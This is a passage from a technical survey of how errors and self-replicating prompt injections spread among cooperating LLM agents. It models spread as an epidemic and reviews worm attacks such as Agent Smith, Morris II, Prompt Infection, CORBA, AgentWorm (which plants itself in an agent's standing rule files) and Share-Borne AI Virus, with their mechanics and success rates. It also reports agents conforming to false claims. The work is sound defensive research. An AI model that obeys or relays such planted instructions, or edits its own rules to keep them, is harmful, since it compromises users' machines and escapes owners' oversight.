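The gap doesn't prove that bad checks caused the failures. Anyone labeling a run that ended with a wrong answer has a reason to judge that some check went wrong. The labels are also less certain than percentages suggest. *MAESTRO* found that language models can disagree about why a run failed, even when they see the same output and correct answer.

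*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST's traces come from agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of MAST's failure modes, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own private context. Private contexts cause other problems, such as an agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs.

### Would a second agent catch the mistake?

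Developers often add a reviewer in the expectation that a second agent will catch the first one's errors. For this to work, the reviewer has to see the evidence, it must not tend to make the same mistakes as the agent it checks, and it has to object when it finds one. Suppose the reader records a wrong rate in 10% of runs. The share of runs in which the error gets past the reviewer is

0.10 × (1 − *e* × *d* × *o*)

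where *e* is the probability that the reviewer sees the evidence, *d* the probability that it then detects the error, and *o* the probability that it then objects. If *e* and *o* are both 1 and *d* is 0.9, the error gets through in only 1% of runs. If *e* and *d* are each 0.5 and *o* is 0.8, it gets through in 8% of runs, and the reviewer has achieved very little. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly three moderate weaknesses can cancel the benefit.

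The analyst and the coder approve the figures having seen only the reader's note, and the LangChain reviewer was in a similar position. A developer can fix this by giving the reviewer the original page as well as the summary, though reading everything twice reduces the savings from dividing the work.

**Independent errors.** The value of *d* depends on the errors the reader makes, not on how well the reviewer reads tables in general. A model that reads 90% of tables correctly may still misread most of the tables that another copy of it misreads. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the reader may therefore approve 18% even when it has the right page. Reid and colleagues call the extreme case, such as the ten agents that all recorded 18%, monoculture collapse.

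Using a different model should help, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Becker and colleagues had three models each write a set of misleading passages, then tested every model on every set. Every model lost between 12 and 55 percentage points of accuracy on each set. The researchers found little sign that a model is especially vulnerable to text from its own family. Sharing a model is dangerous because the agents share its gaps and habits, but models from different companies can also have some of these in common.

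A false claim can spread when agents don't object to it. Reid and colleagues warn of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. Becker and colleagues describe a digital forensics experiment by Trivedi (2026) in which models received an examiner's interpretation of some file timestamps. The interpretation relied on an unsupported claim about Windows 10. Most of the models confirmed it without question, although they had the knowledge to dispute the claim. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view.

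Open flattery may, however, be a minor problem in practice. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types of failure, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree in order to please, was among the rarest, as was stubborn refusal to revise an answer. The count is probably a weaker measure of silent acceptance, because an agent that never questions a premise leaves little in the log to label as sycophancy.

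Debate did help in some of Becker and colleagues' tests. When two or all three agents had read the false passage, debate followed by a vote beat a vote without discussion by up to 24 points. The improvement appeared on all three tasks for GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS, but only in some settings for Llama-3.3. A false passage doesn't erase what a model learned in training, so an agent that still reasons its way to the right answer can probably persuade the others. Correct information also spread better than false information on the common-sense questions. Giving one agent a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three, whereas giving one agent a false passage produced 25% to 28% of the corresponding loss.

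Even so, three misinformed agents scored 16 to 45 points lower after a debate than a single agent that had read nothing false. The debate recovered part of the loss but used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for the simple vote. Keeping the false passage from the agents would have helped more than having them debate it.

Becker and colleagues also tried adding a checker agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. It changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy, and on the moral questions it lowered accuracy by 7 to 8 points for two of the three models. They attribute this to timing, since the agents had already stated their answers by then. The result also shows that objections alone aren't enough, because they can move an agent away from a correct answer as well as a wrong one.

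A simpler measure, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable, worked better. It raised accuracy by up to 18 points in debates where all three agents were misinformed and then voted, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy when the information was true. The agents received the warning before they had committed to an answer. In the company assistant, a similar warning would have to be stored with the reader's note in the shared memory, where the coder currently finds only a number.

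## When a fault grows and when it dies out

The outdated notice reached nearly every agent in six frameworks, while false claims about photosynthesis and black holes mostly shrank as they moved along a chain. In both experiments, agents sometimes passed a claim on and sometimes dropped it. Xie and colleagues combine these two processes in a model similar to those used for epidemics, and derive a condition for a small fault to grow. The condition depends on how readily agents adopt one another's claims, how often they correct themselves, and which agents can send messages to which.

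### Building the model

The model follows a single false claim through a group of agents, round by round. It has four parts:

- **Links.** The matrix *A* has an entry *a*ᵢⱼ for every pair of agents. The entry is 1 if agent *i* reads what agent *j* writes, and 0 otherwise.
- **Adoption.** *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim at round *t*, whether it states the claim or silently relies on it.
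- **Transmission.** *β* is the chance that an agent adopts the claim within one round from one sender that holds it.
- **Correction.** *δ* is the chance that an agent that holds the claim drops it within one round, because it forgets the claim, checks a source or notices a contradiction.

If we count only messages and leave out the shared memory, the company assistant has this link matrix:

| Who reads | Orchestrator | Reader | Analyst | Coder | Mailer |
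|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Orchestrator | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reader | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Analyst | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coder | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mailer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that already holds the claim fails to correct it, and so still holds it in the next round, with probability 1 − *δ*. An agent that does not yet hold the claim may adopt it from another agent. Suppose *β* is 0.3 and an orchestrator that does not yet hold the claim reads two workers, one that certainly holds it and one that holds it with probability 0.5. The orchestrator resists the first with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.85. It resists both with probability 0.7 × 0.85, or about 0.6, so it adopts the claim with probability about 0.4.

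Written for any number of senders, the update rule is

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − Π (1 − *β* *a*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

where Π multiplies the terms for all the agents *j*. The rule works with averages. It gives the expected course of a fault over many runs, and a single run can go quite differently.

### From the update rule to a threshold

When a fault has only just appeared, every *s* is close to zero and the rule becomes simpler. The factor 1 − *s*ᵢ is then nearly 1. The chances from different senders can also be added up, because two of them will rarely succeed in the same round. This leaves

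*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) ≈ (1 − *δ*) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + *β* Σ *a*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ(*t*)

or, for all agents at once, **s**(*t* + 1) ≈ [(1 − *δ*)*I* + *βA*] **s**(*t*), where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged.

Whether the fault grows now depends on what repeated multiplication by *A* does. Imagine that every agent with a copy of a message sends one copy along each of its outgoing links in every round and keeps none. If the orchestrator starts with one copy, its four workers have four copies after one round. Each worker then sends one back, so the orchestrator has four. After two more rounds it has 16. The number of copies quadruples every two rounds, which amounts to doubling every round. This long-run factor per round is the spectral radius of the matrix, written *ρ*(*A*), and for a two-way star with four workers it is 2. (Formally, it is the largest absolute value among the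 matrix's eigenvalues. For a two-way star it equals the square root of the number of workers.)

Suppose that in the star *β* is 0.3 and *δ* is 0.2, and that each of the four workers holds the claim with some small probability *x* and the orchestrator with probability 2*x*. In the next round, the orchestrator's probability is 0.8 × 2*x* plus 0.3 × 4*x*, or 2.8*x*, and each worker's is 0.8 × *x* plus 0.3 × 2*x*, or 1.4*x*. Both probabilities have grown by a factor of 1.4, so the orchestrator's is still twice a worker's. Wherever the fault starts in the star, repeated rounds bring the probabilities closer to this two-to-one ratio.

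The general growth factor is 1 − *δ* + *βρ*(*A*). It exceeds 1, and a small fault therefore grows, when

*βρ*(*A*) > *δ*

For the star with *δ* = 0.2, the fault grows if *β* is above 0.1 and dies out if *β* is below 0.1. Other arrangements of five agents have other thresholds:

| Arrangement | Spectral radius | Growth factor at *β* = 0.3, *δ* = 0.2 | *β* above which a fault grows at *δ* = 0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
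| One-way chain | 0 | 0.8 | None |
| Two-way chain | 1.73 | 1.32 | 0.12 |
| Two-way star | 2 | 1.4 | 0.10 |
| Mesh | 4 | 2.0 | 0.05 |

Shared memory makes the company assistant more like the mesh than the star, so its agents have to be about twice as resistant to one another's claims to stay below the threshold.

### The first rounds in a star

The growth factor describes the long run. Most agent workflows end after a few rounds, and over that time it matters where the fault starts. If the orchestrator begins with the false claim, it still holds it after one round with probability 0.8, and each of the four workers has adopted it with probability 0.3. The expected number of carriers is 0.8 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.0. If a worker begins with it, only the orchestrator can adopt it in the first round, and the expected number is 0.8 + 0.3, or 1.1. The full update rule gives these numbers for later rounds:

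| Round | Carriers, starting at the orchestrator | Carriers, starting at a worker |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Long run | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Growth slows well before all five agents hold the claim, because fewer are left to adopt it and those that hold it keep dropping it. In the model, the starting point affects how fast the fault spreads but not where it levels off.

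Where a fault starts also affects how often it dies out before spreading, which the averages don't show. A fault that starts at a worker dies out if the worker corrects itself before the orchestrator adopts the fault. With the same rates, this happens in about 32% of runs that start at a worker, even though the system is well above the threshold. Only about 6% of faults that start at the orchestrator die out without spreading, because all four workers would have to resist the fault until the orchestrator corrects itself.

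A fault that will die out can still spread at first. With *β* at 0.08, the fault is below the threshold, but if it starts at the orchestrator, the expected number of carriers rises to about 1.14 in the second round before falling. If the mailer sends its letters in that round, the fault can affect them before it starts to decline.

### A chain that breaks the criterion

In a one-way chain, the spectral radius is zero. Each agent sends its copies forward and the last agent has nowhere to send them, so no copies are left after five rounds. The spectral radius is also zero in any other arrangement without a loop, because no agent's output ever comes back to it. By this criterion, every fault in such an arrangement dies out, however readily the agents adopt it.

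Yet a fault can easily travel the whole length of a chain. With *β* at 0.9 and one attempt at each link, it gets through all four links in about 66% of runs. Here "dying out" only means that nothing renews the fault at the start of the chain once the first agent has dropped it, so the fault can still reach the last agent.

The experiments of Xie and colleagues include exactly this case. To test the model, they built groups of five agents and ran each arrangement 20 times for five rounds. They gave one agent a randomly generated codeword and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the exact codeword. Their chain had links in the forward direction only, their star had links both ways between a hub and four workers, and their mesh was complete. They then chose the *β* and *δ* that best reproduced the observed curves:

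| Arrangement | Spectral radius | Fitted *β* | Fitted *δ* | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

For the chain, *βρ*(*A*) is zero and the correction rate *δ* is 0.5% per round, so by the criterion the fault should not grow. The codeword still reached 92% of the agents. The runs lasted only five rounds, and at that correction rate the first agent would need about 140 rounds to halve its chance of holding the codeword.

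Xie and colleagues also tried a chain with some backward links, each included with probability 0.3. If *β* and *δ* stay the same, every backward link creates a loop and can only speed up the spread. The codeword reached 82% of the agents in this version, fewer than in the plain chain. With 20 runs of each version, the difference could be chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that the spectral radius determined the outcome.

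### What the fitted numbers can and can't tell us

The update rule is better supported than the threshold. Its curves typically miss the observed shares by only 3 to 7 percentage points. However, Xie and colleagues fitted two parameters separately for each arrangement, using just four points of each curve, and started the model from the coverage observed after the first round. So the good fit shows only that the rule can describe such a curve after the fact. A stronger test would fit *β* and *δ* on one arrangement and predict the others.

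The fitted values suggest that this would fail. If *β* measured how readily an agent adopts a claim, it should be roughly the same in a chain and a mesh of similar agents, but it is 0.92 in the chain and 0.37 in the mesh. One likely reason is that the rule counts every sender as a separate attempt at persuasion. An agent in the mesh reads four others that all repeat the same codeword, and the fourth repetition probably adds little to the third, which the fit can only account for by lowering *β*. Anyone who used a *β* measured in a chain to estimate the risk in a mesh would therefore overestimate it.

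The correction rates are harder still to interpret. A random codeword isn't true or false, so an agent has no reason to correct it. Xie and colleagues also counted all agents as infected for the remaining rounds once every agent in a run had the codeword, so no later recovery in that run could be counted. One would expect values of *δ* near zero from this design, and we can learn little from them about how often agents would drop a wrong delivery rate. When *δ* is exactly zero, as in the star, any arrangement with a loop satisfies the criterion for any positive *β*, so the criterion no longer separates dangerous systems from safe ones.

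Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to real attacks that planted a false claim tied to a task, and the typical error rose to about 17 percentage points. CrewAI and LangGraph both had four agents arranged in a star and lay far above the threshold, yet the attacks corrupted the final product in 42% of CrewAI runs and almost all LangGraph runs. With a strict message filter switched on in LangGraph, *βρ*(*A*) still exceeded *δ* by 0.07. The criterion therefore predicted growth, but a growth factor of 1.07 makes little difference in a handful of rounds, and only 4% of agents held the false claim at the end.

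The paper describes its criterion as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk, and that seems right. For a workflow with a few rounds, a developer would learn more by running the update rule forward from each agent in turn than by checking which side of the threshold the system is on. The model is still useful for identifying what can be changed: how readily agents adopt claims, how often they correct them, and whether a fault can return to an agent that has already dropped it.

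### Starting at the hub or at a worker

In the tracer experiment, the outdated notice spread at different speeds depending on how the agents were connected, as expected. In chains, adoption rose step by step as each agent took its turn. In stars, it jumped once the hub had adopted the notice, and LangGraph reached high coverage by the second message step. In the two mesh frameworks, where all agents read a shared conversation, the notice spread to nearly every agent within three steps.

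Xie and colleagues then varied where the false claim started in the two star frameworks. The infection rate was 100% in both when they planted it in the hub, but 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when they planted it in a worker. It isn't clear what these percentages measure. In a group of four, the worker with the planted claim is already 25% of the agents, so 9.7% can hardly be the average share of agents that adopted it. It may be a share of runs, or of the other agents. The ratios of hub to worker rates, about 10 in LangGraph and 6 in CrewAI, are still informative if both rates measure the same thing.

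These gaps are much larger than the model predicts. In a star with three workers, it predicts that a fault at the hub contributes about 1.7 times as much to later growth as a fault at a worker. But the model uses the same *β* for every link, even though a worker receives the hub's message as its assignment, while the hub receives a worker's message as a result to assess and combine with others.

Suppose the company assistant's workers adopt a claim from the orchestrator with probability 0.9, and the orchestrator adopts one from a worker with probability 0.1. The growth factor is still 1.4, because growth in a star depends on round trips, and 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.3 × 0.3. But after one round, a fault that started at the orchestrator has 4.4 expected carriers, while one that started at a worker has 0.9. Two systems with the same spectral radius and growth factor can therefore differ greatly in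 how much the starting point matters.

A hub can both contain a fault and spread it. In a pure star, anything one worker writes passes through the hub before another worker reads it. If the hub rejects a faulty claim, that single check protects all the other workers. If the hub accepts the claim, or makes the mistake itself, its next assignments carry the fault to all the workers at once.

In the company assistant, the orchestrator has all of this power to spread errors, but it can't stop every error because a worker's mistake can bypass it through the shared memory.

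### Faulty agents in six older systems

In an earlier experiment, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured damage to the finished work rather than the spread of claims. They used two methods to make one agent at a time faulty in six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In the first, a language model rewrote the agent's role description so that the agent would make inconspicuous mistakes. In the second, the agent worked normally, but a language model inserted errors into its messages, by default into a fifth of the lines or sentences.

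The six systems had three kinds of structure. In linear systems, work passed in one direction; in flat systems, agents exchanged messages as equals; and in hierarchical systems, a higher-level agent such as a judge received the work of several others. Average performance across programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts fell by 5.5% in the hierarchical systems, 10.5% in the flat ones and 23.7% in the linear ones. The ranking was the same for both models and both methods of creating faults. The size of the hierarchical drop is less certain, since the paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods.

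This does not prove that hubs make systems safe. The faulty agent was always a worker, such as a coder or a debater, and never the judge. The hierarchical systems also had several agents working on the same question, and Huang and colleagues attribute their resilience to the higher-level agent seeing several versions of the answer. In a company assistant with one reader, the orchestrator would have nothing to compare. The mix of tasks may also have helped the hierarchical systems' results, because two of the six systems worked only on programming, where faults did the most damage, and neither was hierarchical.

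Huang and colleagues tested faults higher up in two of the other systems. In CAMEL, the pair of agents scored 25.3 on programming when the agent giving instructions was faulty, and 29.3 when the agent following them was faulty. In MetaGPT, the score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder. Both results fit the pattern that a fault does more damage when it starts with the agent that hands out the work. However, with 164 programming problems, each difference is only about as large as its standard error.

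Other results from the same experiment are relevant to both rates in the model. Obvious errors seem to spread less. When the researchers raised the share of faulty lines in a message from 40% to 60%, performance improved in three systems, because the errors became so obvious that other agents asked for corrections. In a system that lets agents debate, inserted errors raised the score on judging texts by up to 12%. An obvious error can lead agents to find an older, unnoticed mistake as well. In the CAMEL example, one agent told the other to fix an inserted error, and the revised code also corrected a fault that had been there from the start.

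Designers can also increase correction. In a linear programming system with three agents, inserted errors cut the score from 76.2 to 40.9. Telling every agent that it may challenge what it receives brought the score back to 72.0, and also adding an inspector that reviewed all messages brought it to 73.8. The links among the original three agents stayed the same. The models tested are now far behind the best, and newer ones may detect more errors or make subtler ones, so the percentages are best read as historical results.

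### Comparisons that disagree

In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared networks of agents with different patterns of links, attacking them with misinformation, bias and harmful content over repeated rounds of exchange. The summary of the 2024 preprint reports that star-shaped networks were more susceptible to attack. This needn't contradict Huang and colleagues' finding that hierarchy protects, because the hub of a star may judge competing answers to a question in one network and mainly relay what it has read in another.

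The ranking can also change with the kind of task. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) measured how often a single agent and groups of agents carried out harmful tasks. On OS-Harm, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the rate was 4.5% for the single agent, 9.1% for a star, 13.6% for a mesh and 15.9% for a chain. In a test of generating malicious code, the chain's rate reached 42.5%. But on BrowserART, which uses web browsers, the mesh had a lower rate than the single agent, which had a rate of 10%.

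*Architecture Matters* attributes this to how much of the task each agent can see. In a mesh, the planning agents see the whole task and can recognise it as harmful. On BrowserART, they refused 78% of tasks at the planning stage. In a chain, an agent may receive only one innocuous-looking step. These experiments tested harmful requests, not the spread of a false claim, but they show how an extra link between agents can also carry the information that stops a failure. Yang and colleagues make the general point that the same architecture may raise the risk with one set of models, roles or protected properties and lower it with another.

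### The figure of 17.2

The most striking number on this subject comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement on six benchmarks, with the same tools and a matched computing budget for each arrangement. They report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central orchestrator holds the factor to 4.4. It would be easy to conclude that a group without an orchestrator is 17 times as likely to fail as a single agent, but the failure rates show nothing of the kind:

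| Arrangement | "Error amplification" | Tasks failed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53% |
| Central orchestrator | 4.4 | 54% |
| Orchestrator plus links between workers | 5.1 | 55% |
| Peers that debate | 7.8 | 52% |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 63% |

The amplification factors come from an analysis of the tokens in the execution records. Kim and colleagues describe them as an estimate of the extra computation that coordination failures cause. They define the ratio of failure rates separately and give values of only about 1.1 to 1.3 for it.

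A ratio of failure rates could not have reached 17.2 in any case. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that when *n* agents work on separate parts of a task, and the whole fails if any part does, the chance of failure is at most *n* times that of one agent. Kim and colleagues used up to four agents in their main experiments and up to nine in a separate test of group size.

The arrangement with the highest factor, 17.2, also had no links between its agents. Each worked alone, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. An error in one agent couldn't reach another, so the factor doesn't measure the spread of faults between agents. By a more direct measure in the same study, independent agents made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent. Arrangements in which an orchestrator or other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer on average.

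Kim and colleagues also tested whether the amplification factor helped predict success after they controlled for other properties of the arrangements. Neither the factor by itself nor its interaction with the number of tools had a statistically significant effect. The test was unlikely to detect one, because the researchers used a single value of the factor for each arrangement across all benchmarks. They conclude that efficiency and overhead explain the differences in performance better than the spread of errors does.

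In the same study, agents left out information they needed at a rate of 8.3% with a central orchestrator, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for a single agent. Coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 1.8% with a central orchestrator, 3.2% among peers, and 12.4% when workers had links to each other as well as to the orchestrator. The company assistant, with its hub and shared memory, probably most resembles this last arrangement.

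The effect of an orchestrator depended on the task. Compared with a single agent, a team with an orchestrator did 80.8% better on financial analysis, where agents could research news, filings and operations separately. It did 50.3% worse on a planning game in which each step depended on the one before.

Cutting links between agents helps contain faults, but it also blocks the useful work those links carry. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) cites research on how agents are connected, in which moderately sparse communication did best because it held back errors while still letting useful information through.

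## Instructions that copy themselves between agents

The wrong delivery rate in the company assistant spreads because other agents need a rate for their work. It stops spreading once the letters have gone out, because no agent needs it anymore. An attacker can plant an instruction that includes an order to pass it on to other agents. Such an instruction can spread even if no agent needs it for its work.

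A false claim spreads when the next agent relies on it, which can happen during that agent's normal task. An injected instruction spreads only if the next agent follows it, which usually means doing something outside its task. Instructions are easier to stop in one way, because a model trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse them, while that training does not teach it to question a false but plausible rate rise. They are harder to stop in another way, because they can pass through agents that have no use for their contents, whereas a false claim about parcels affects only agents that deal with parcels.

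### Reading, acting and reproducing

An instruction copies itself between agents in three steps. First, an agent reads the text, for example on a web page or in a message. Next, it follows the text as an instruction. Then it copies the text somewhere another agent will read it, such as a reply or a shared file. If the second agent does the same, the instruction keeps spreading without further work by the attacker. Security researchers call a program that spreads this way a worm, and the part that does the harm its payload.

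An ordinary prompt injection needs only the first two steps. The third is difficult for a language model because agents tend to summarise and rephrase what they read, and a copy can spread further only if it includes the instruction to copy as well as the payload. If a summary keeps the harmful task and drops that instruction, the next agent may do some damage but will not infect other agents.

Suppose each infected agent exposes four others, and each of those reads and accepts the text with probability 0.8, acts on it with probability 0.8 and reproduces it intact with probability 0.3. Each infected agent then infects about 0.8 others on average (4 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3), and the outbreak shrinks. If the probability of an intact copy rises to 0.5, the average rises to about 1.3 and the outbreak grows, at least at first. Attackers have therefore looked for ways to keep the copies intact.

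### Four early attacks

In February 2024, Xiangming Gu and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and other institutions tested the first of these attacks on simulated agents built on LLaVA, a model that takes in images as well as text. According to ZDNET's *As AI agents spread, so do the risks, scholars say*, the agents chatted in pairs. One chose an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other stored the image and answered. The researchers gave a single agent, "Agent Smith", a subtly altered image that led agents to produce harmful questions and answers. They also put harmful text in the chat history for the agents to draw on.

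After 27 to 31 rounds of chat, almost all the agents carried the image and behaved harmfully. Attacking the pairs one after another, without any copying, would have reached at most about an eighth of the agents in 32 rounds.

A short equation explains the difference. Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the image, and let the agents pair up at random in each round. A carrier asks the question half of the time, and its partner is still clean with probability 1 − *c*. If the image then passes on with probability *β*, and carriers lose it with probability *γ* per round, the share changes like this:

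*c*(*t* + 1) = *c*(*t*) + ½*β* *c*(*t*)[1 − *c*(*t*)] − *γ* *c*(*t*)

While *c* is small, it grows by a factor of 1 + *β*/2 − *γ* per round. Applied to random pairs, the general growth threshold therefore means that the image spreads if *β* is greater than 2*γ* and dies out otherwise. If the image always passes on and no agent loses it, the factor is 1.5, and a population ten times as large takes only about six more rounds to infect. ZDNET reports that Gu and colleagues likewise concluded that lowering the infection rate or speeding up recovery far enough would bring the infected share to zero. They called the design of a practical defence an open problem.

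The agents in this simulation passed on the attack as an image file, so it did not degrade as they copied it. The model never had to rewrite the attack in its own words.

Morris II, which Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi also presented in 2024, spread by email. It targeted assistants that look up earlier emails when they draft new ones. An assistant could copy text from a malicious email into an outgoing message, which then reached the next person's assistant. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentWorm* that Morris II did not gain lasting control of an assistant. Its influence ended once the assistant stopped retrieving the malicious email.

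Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested the attack within a group of agents working on one task. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page, and others, such as a strategist, an editor and a writer, refined the result in turn. They planted a self-copying instruction in the outside document and paired each of 120 user requests with three kinds of attack (scams, manipulated content and malware links), for 360 test pairs. For comparison, they used an injection that passed an order to the second agent but did not copy itself.

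When every agent could see the full message history, the self-copying attack was about 14% more successful than the attack without copying for GPT-4o, and 209% more successful for GPT-3.5. When each agent saw only part of the history, the self-copying attack succeeded about 20% less often than with the full history, but the attack without copying rarely got past the second agent. Copying is therefore most useful to an attacker when agents see little of one another's work. With the full history, however, the attack without copying did about 8% better at stealing data from a larger group, probably because agents that had to retrieve, pass on and send data made more mistakes when they also had to reproduce the instruction.

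Lee and Tiwari sorted the failed self-copying attacks by cause and found that GPT-4o had ignored the instruction in 66% of them, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5. Attacks on GPT-3.5 more often failed by accident, for instance because the model garbled the copy. GPT-4o was the stronger model but not the safer one, because when it did follow the instruction, the attack was more likely to work as intended.

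The same paper includes simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that met in random pairs, with one agent infected from the start. On average, all 10 agents in the smallest town carried the instruction by turn 4.7, and all 20 in the next smallest by turn 6.3. An agent could pass the instruction on only if the text was in its context the next time it spoke. To spread this way, the instruction therefore also had to manipulate the score agents used to choose which memories to recall. Without the manipulation, GPT-4o rated the text's importance at about 2 out of 10 rather than 10, agents recalled other memories instead, and the infection disappeared after three turns.

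CORBA (contagious recursive blocking attack), published in 2025, showed that a self-copying instruction can do harm with no other payload. Each infected agent gets stuck in pointless repetition and passes the instruction to the agents it can reach, until the group stops doing useful work. The attack targets availability, meaning whether the system works when needed, so a filter that looks only for stolen data or dangerous commands could miss it.

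### AgentWorm

These attacks ran on systems that researchers had built for the purpose. Zhang and colleagues instead tested a worm on unmodified OpenClaw, an open-source program that people use to run their own agents. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. It connects an agent to over 50 messaging platforms and can run commands on the user's computer. It also keeps the agent's standing rules in text files and adds them to the model's context at the start of every session.

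AgentWorm is designed to make an agent write the worm's text into those files. If the agent does, every new session starts with that text among its standing rules, and the agent doesn't have to be persuaded again. The text also causes the agent to offer copies to other agents during ordinary conversation.

The researchers tested three routes of infection: the infected agent could point its neighbour to a web page, recommend a "skill" (an add-on package from a public marketplace) or send the text directly in a message. They combined each route with three payloads, which gathered information about the computer, wasted its resources or took remote commands. They ran each combination 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the text entered the rules, the payload ran after a restart, and the agent then included the infectious text in its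 reply to a harmless message.

| Model | Web page | Skill package | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| Average | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

GLM-5 resisted most web pages and messages but accepted nine out of ten skill packages, presumably because following a package's setup steps looks like normal work. The skill figures may be somewhat higher than in real use, because the researchers installed the packages in advance, which may have removed a point where an agent could refuse.

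Repeated attempts also help the attacker. An infected agent had up to three attempts of eight conversational turns each. After the first attempt, success rates ranged from 22% for Kimi to 62% for MiniMax and averaged about 46%. Further attempts raised the rate from 54% to 78% for DeepSeek, but only from 48% to 56% for GLM-5. If each attempt had independently had the same 48% chance of success, three attempts would have brought GLM-5 to 86%, so most of its refusals seem to have been stable.

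The worm's success varied with its payload in Zhang and colleagues' trials, although they conclude that the payload makes no difference. The average success rate ranged from 57% to 69% depending on the payload. With GLM-5 and direct messages, information gathering succeeded in 62% of trials and remote control in only 16%.

A more convincing result is that agents can spread the worm without carrying out its payload. Kimi wrote the text into its rules in 65% of trials, passed it on in 55% and ran the payload in 48%, so in some trials it refused the dangerous command but still offered the worm to others. An owner who checked only for harmful commands would not notice that the agent was spreading the worm in those trials.

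### How far the copies travelled

Zhang and colleagues tested longer chains, running 30 for each route with a limit of five hops, or transfers between agents. Skill packages spread for 4.8 hops on average, web pages for 4.1 and direct messages for 3.0. Agents that recommend a skill package or web page point to a file that stays the same at every hop. A direct message passes through a language model each time, and over several hops a coordinator's order turned into a colleague's suggestion, with vaguer directions. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) also studies this loss of meaning from copy to copy.

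The researchers then projected an outbreak across 40,000 agents. They assumed that in each cycle, every agent meets five others and owners clean 5% of infected agents. Even with Kimi, the most resistant model, about 95% of agents would be infected in the long run. If owners cleaned half of the infected agents each cycle, the infected share would still settle between 37% and 58%, depending on the model.

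These projections depend heavily on the researchers' assumption of five contacts per cycle. With one contact per cycle and half of the infected agents cleaned, the same formula predicts that the worm dies out for all five models. The projections also treat every contact as a full attack with up to three attempts. Nobody has measured how often OpenClaw agents hold such conversations with new partners, so the projections are best read as showing what would follow from these assumptions.

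### Assistants that never talk to each other

The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) have no direct contact and are linked only by the ordinary exchange of documents. Each belongs to one person, keeps a private memory and acts only when that person asks. For example, Alice's assistant reads a report and later helps her write a handover note, which Bob then gives to his assistant.

For an instruction to spread here, Alice's assistant has to store it in memory, recall it during an unrelated writing task and put a working copy into the new document. When assistants had to do this from memory alone, they shortened, rephrased or left out parts of the instruction, and it got weaker with each hop. The main experiments therefore gave the attacker an outside service that restored the instruction's full text. An infected assistant had to remember only the attacker's goal and an order to send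 its documents through that service.

The researchers built 36 simulated settings, including hospitals, software teams and households, with 3 to 12 people each. They developed the attack in 12 of these, then froze its wording before testing it in new settings with new attacker goals. They didn't count an assistant as infected by another assistant if it had read the original poisoned document. In larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, the attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants, and the longest chains had eight hops.

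This is stronger evidence about current models than AgentWorm, which tested no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But it measures a carefully prepared attack. An AI agent searched for effective wording for each target model, and people stepped in when it stalled. The search had no fixed limit and ended for each model only when an attack had survived a second hop in development. The result shows that such an attack exists for GPT-5.6 Luna, but gives much less information about how an improvised one would do.

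### Eight towns under attack

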